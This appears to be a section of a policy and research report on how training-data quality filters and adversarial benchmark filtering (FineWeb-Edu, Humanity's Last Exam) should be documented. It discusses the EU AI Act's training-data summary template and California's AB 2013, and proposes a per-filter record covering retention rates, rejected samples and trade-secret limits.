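For benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues' BetterBench, also from 2024, sets out 46 criteria of good practice, including that developers document how they built the test. That would cover adversarial filtering in general terms, but none of the criteria specifically addresses the relationship between the models that filtered a test and the models evaluated on it. None of the five formats requires an estimate of how many rejected examples were useful.

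### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including openly licensed ones, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

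The template largely exempts quality filters. Providers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers, but the instructions say such measures "do not include data selection practices". The section on synthetic data likewise excludes "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data". The European Commission says it wanted to protect the precise way providers curate their data.

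These exclusions treat similar uses of a model differently. Providers probably have to name a model that grades answers during reinforcement learning, because the template counts AI feedback as synthetic data, but they do not have to name one that rates web pages, even if its ratings determine which of trillions of tokens are kept. It is also unclear whether they must mention a filter that removes lawful but dangerous text, such as the one built for *Deep Ignorance*.

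One instruction does apply to quality filters, requiring a provider that used only part of a large public dataset to indicate its general approach to selecting that part. Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets under the template. The provider could probably comply with one sentence saying that it used a quality classifier.

Readers cannot work out a retention rate from the summaries, because providers report the size of their processed data. For text, they choose one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu would fall in that range at either of its thresholds, with 1.3 trillion or 5.4 trillion tokens.

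Providers that crawl the web themselves must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. A site could therefore appear on the list even if a filter discarded nearly all its pages. The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is. Lists of languages and domains will help, but they cannot show whether a filter removed one region's pages more often than another's.

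### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have required more detail about filtering. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that called for "a description of any cleaning, processing, or modification", and a later analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee has nearly the same wording. The enacted text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, requires developers to state only "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" and its purpose. Legislators also dropped a requirement for sample values from the data.

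A developer could arguably comply with California's AB 2013 by stating that it filtered its data to improve quality. The law requires only a "high-level" summary, and Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law does not define "high-level".

AB 2013 is in force, but xAI, which develops the Grok models, challenged it in court in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

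*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data broadly and left out details of particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says that OpenAI's summary covers each of the 12 required topics briefly and that Anthropic's is more structured, and it expects other developers to follow these examples. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's summary groups data from all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. Even if a summary grouped this way named a filter, readers could not tell which models the filter had affected.

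Voluntary disclosure by large developers is also limited. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean each company became more secretive.

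Both laws concern training data. Neither requires the makers of a benchmark to explain how they chose its questions.

### A record for each filter

The failures described in earlier sections suggest what a better record would contain. Developers could attach a separate record for each filter in the pipeline to an existing datasheet or Croissant file.

| Entry | Failure it would help to expose |
|---|---|
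| Filter model and version | Several corpora share one model's errors |
| Prompt or reference texts | The standard itself excludes useful text, such as legal analysis |
| Threshold, and how the developer chose it | The developer tuned the filter to particular benchmarks |
| Retention rate by group | A dialect loses much of its share while the overall rate barely changes |
| Random sample of rejected examples | The filter discards useful or harmless text |
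| Agreement with human raters | The rating model makes consistent errors that its classifier copies |
| Results under a second filter model | A rejection depends on which model did the rating |
| Kinship between filter models and tested models | A score is circular |

Each step needs its own record because a combined retention rate would not show which step removed a group's pages. In the audit of 10 million websites, for example, the clearest geographical losses came from the language checks.

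The record should also cover examples the filter model refused to judge. When Idahl and colleagues had commercial models label documents for propella-1, the providers' content filters sometimes blocked problematic documents, and the researchers labelled a small number by hand. A developer who dropped such documents would add a harm filter without recording it.

The sample of rejected examples has to be fairly large. In the invented corpus used earlier, where the filter discarded 30,000 useful documents, a check of 1,000 rejected documents would find about 34 useful ones. That is enough to estimate that the filter discarded between roughly 20,000 and 40,000 useful documents. Developers could add a second sample from just below the threshold, where mistakes are probably more common, but they would have to keep it separate to avoid distorting the estimate.

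Retention rates depend on how the developer assigned documents to groups, so the record would have to name that method too. This is especially important if the filter and the group labels come from related models, as in the audit of CLIP, because the two may share errors.

### Two worked entries

The table shows how much of the record can be filled in from public documents for FineWeb-Edu and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). "Partial" includes cases where outside researchers supplied the missing information.

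| Entry | FineWeb-Edu | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Filter model and version | Stated | Partial: models named, exact versions given only for the final evaluation |
| Prompt or reference texts | Stated | Partial: two descriptions of the answer format differ |
| Threshold, and how chosen | Stated | Partial: two versions of the rule for multiple choice |
| Retention rate by group | Partial: overall rate and some subjects | Partial: overall counts only |
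| Sample of rejected examples | Partial: the unfiltered corpus is public, so anyone can draw one | Absent |
| Agreement with human raters | Partial: a later outside study of 100 selected pages | Partial: expert disagreement on accepted questions |
| Results under a second filter model | Partial: Su and colleagues compared other raters | Absent |
| Kinship with tested models | Partial: readers can infer it from the rater's name | Partial: readers can infer it from the filter models' names |

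FineWeb-Edu's documentation is thorough about how the filter works but less so about its mistakes. Idahl and colleagues note that, in the developers' own analysis, the filter clearly favoured education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. That helps a developer identify which subjects are scarce in the corpus, but it does not show how the filter treats different dialects or regions.

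The documents for HLE are detailed, but they are inconsistent on a few points that affect which questions passed the filter. In the main text, Phan and colleagues write that a multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. In an appendix, they write that all but one of the models had to fail. Suppose a question with an image has five answer options, and one of the four models that could read it answers correctly. The average is 25% and guessing would give 20%, so the question passes under the appendix's rule but not the main text's.

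The record also needs an entry for the grader. During filtering, GPT-4o decided whether each model's answer, including its own, matched the key. If it failed to recognise a correct answer, an easy question could look like one that every model had answered wrongly. The organisers knew of this risk, since they told reviewers to check that the models' answers were actually wrong.

Retention rates by subject would be particularly useful for HLE. Mathematics makes up about 41% of the final questions, but the paper does not give its share of the submissions, so readers cannot tell whether the 41% is high because models failed mathematics questions more often or because contributors submitted more of them. Contributors could also revise a question after a model answered it correctly for the wrong reasons, for example by changing the number of answer options. A log of these revisions would show how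 many of the 70,000 attempts were new questions.

Even the human check needs a fuller description. The published disagreement rate of 15.4% comes from a sample of 300 questions, after the organisers had used an earlier sample to find and fix common faults. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers after several reviews and replies from the question writers. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to make a question disputed. Documentation would need to state the rule used, since that choice changes the rate by about seven points. All these figures cover only questions the organisers accepted, so they don't measure how many good questions the filter models rejected.

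### Trade secrets

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their filters private. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding that FineWeb-Edu matched the next-best open dataset on MMLU with about an eighth of the training tokens. A company that discovered a similarly effective filter would save a lot of computing time, and so could its competitors if it published the prompt and threshold. In its lawsuit, xAI makes the broader claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

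Open Future (2024), a group that campaigned for a detailed European template, argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket reason to withhold information about training data. This is persuasive for filters, because some entries in the record reveal much more than others. A competitor could copy a filter from its prompt and threshold, but not from knowing that it keeps 40% of useful pages in one dialect and 70% of the rest, or that people agreed with the rating model on 80% of a sample. Disclosing kinship also reveals little if the developer names only the model family. Retention rates by subject are a harder case, because competitors could learn something about the data mixture from them.

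For the more sensitive entries, developers could give auditors access under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors would read the prompt and a sample of rejected text, then publish error rates without publishing either. This is a weaker remedy than open data because other researchers could not check the auditors' judgments, but it would reveal more than the summaries published so far. The European AI Office can check whether providers have filled in the template correctly, but this offers little help here because the template requires so little information about quality filters.

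### Private and dangerous text

Publishing the examples that a harm filter rejected could cause the harm the filter was meant to prevent. The examples may include people's bank statements or instructions for making weapons. Replacing the text with web addresses would not solve the problem, because the list would direct readers to the dangerous pages.

Summary statistics are the safer choice for such filters. A developer could ask qualified people to read a random sample in private, then publish the share they considered harmless, broken down by subject. Outsiders have good reason to want at least this much disclosure. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports California's law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It adds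 that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed the data unless the developer discloses it.

Most pages that a quality filter rejects raise fewer concerns, because they are already in a public crawl and the filter rejected them for being uninformative or badly written. Some still contain personal details, however. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing only each page's score and its location in Common Crawl, so that researchers can look up the text without the developers distributing new copies.

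Idahl and colleagues have shown that releasing scores is practical. They published more than three billion sets of document labels, covering English and 14 other European languages, for corpora that include FineWeb-2 and Nemotron-CC. Anyone can use the labels to see which kinds of page a different threshold would remove. But the labels don't cover pages that earlier filters had already removed from these corpora, and they all come from one rating model.

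Rejected benchmark questions are easier to release because publishing them would not reveal any of the current test. With the contributors' permission, HLE's organisers could publish a sample of the questions that the filter models answered correctly. Auditors could then measure how common wrong answer keys were among the submissions before filtering, and how much filtering raised that rate.

### Spam and cost

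Publishing a filter also helps website owners tailor their pages to pass it. Someone who wanted advertisements in future training data could rewrite them until they passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier. But secrecy offers limited protection. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's Wikipedia-style rewriting got several percent of pages past the threshold without using the classifier's scores. Developers can also wait until they have collected the text to publish a filter, because spammers cannot change an existing crawl. Spammers could still prepare for the next crawl if the developer reused the filter.

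The record would require little computing, reading time or storage by a large developer's standards. Using Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model as a second filter to rate a random million documents would take about 10 processor-hours, whereas scoring all of FineWeb for FineWeb-Edu took 6,000. If three people each read 1,000 rejected pages at a minute per page, they would spend 50 hours in total. A 16-byte identifier and a one-byte score for each of the 9.7 billion documents that remained after deduplication for Olmo 3 would fill about 165 gigabytes, far less than the text itself.

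These estimates leave out the harder work of finding people who know a particular dialect or specialist subject. A small team could start with the entries that take almost no effort to record, such as the model's version, prompt and threshold, and publish the scores so that others can fill in the rest.

### Whether documentation changes practice

The evidence that such records change practice comes mostly from individual cases. In two of them, developers examined what their own filters rejected and then changed the filters. The team behind the cybersecurity model mentioned earlier abandoned most of its hand-written rules. Idahl and colleagues recount the other case, in which Su and colleagues found that common hand-written rules removed 18% of high-quality tokens. Models performed better when documents that the classifiers rated highly were exempt from those rules.

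FutureHouse, an outside group, could challenge HLE's chemistry and biology answers because the organisers had released the questions with their solutions. The organisers then reviewed those subjects themselves, and Phan and colleagues say discussions with other researchers helped inspire HLE-Rolling.

Later auditors left a much fuller record of their own decisions. Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects they found into 19 categories and logged which part of each question they changed. They also released the 689 questions they could not resolve, each with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert needed to settle it. Another team can start from those notes instead of repeating the whole review.

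The disclosure laws have had a more limited effect so far. OpenAI and Anthropic posted new documents in response to AB 2013, so a legal duty can get companies to publish something. But companies have little reason to describe their filters when the law requires them to say only whether they cleaned the data and why. California could restore the phrase "a description of" from the earlier bill to test whether stronger wording produces better records.
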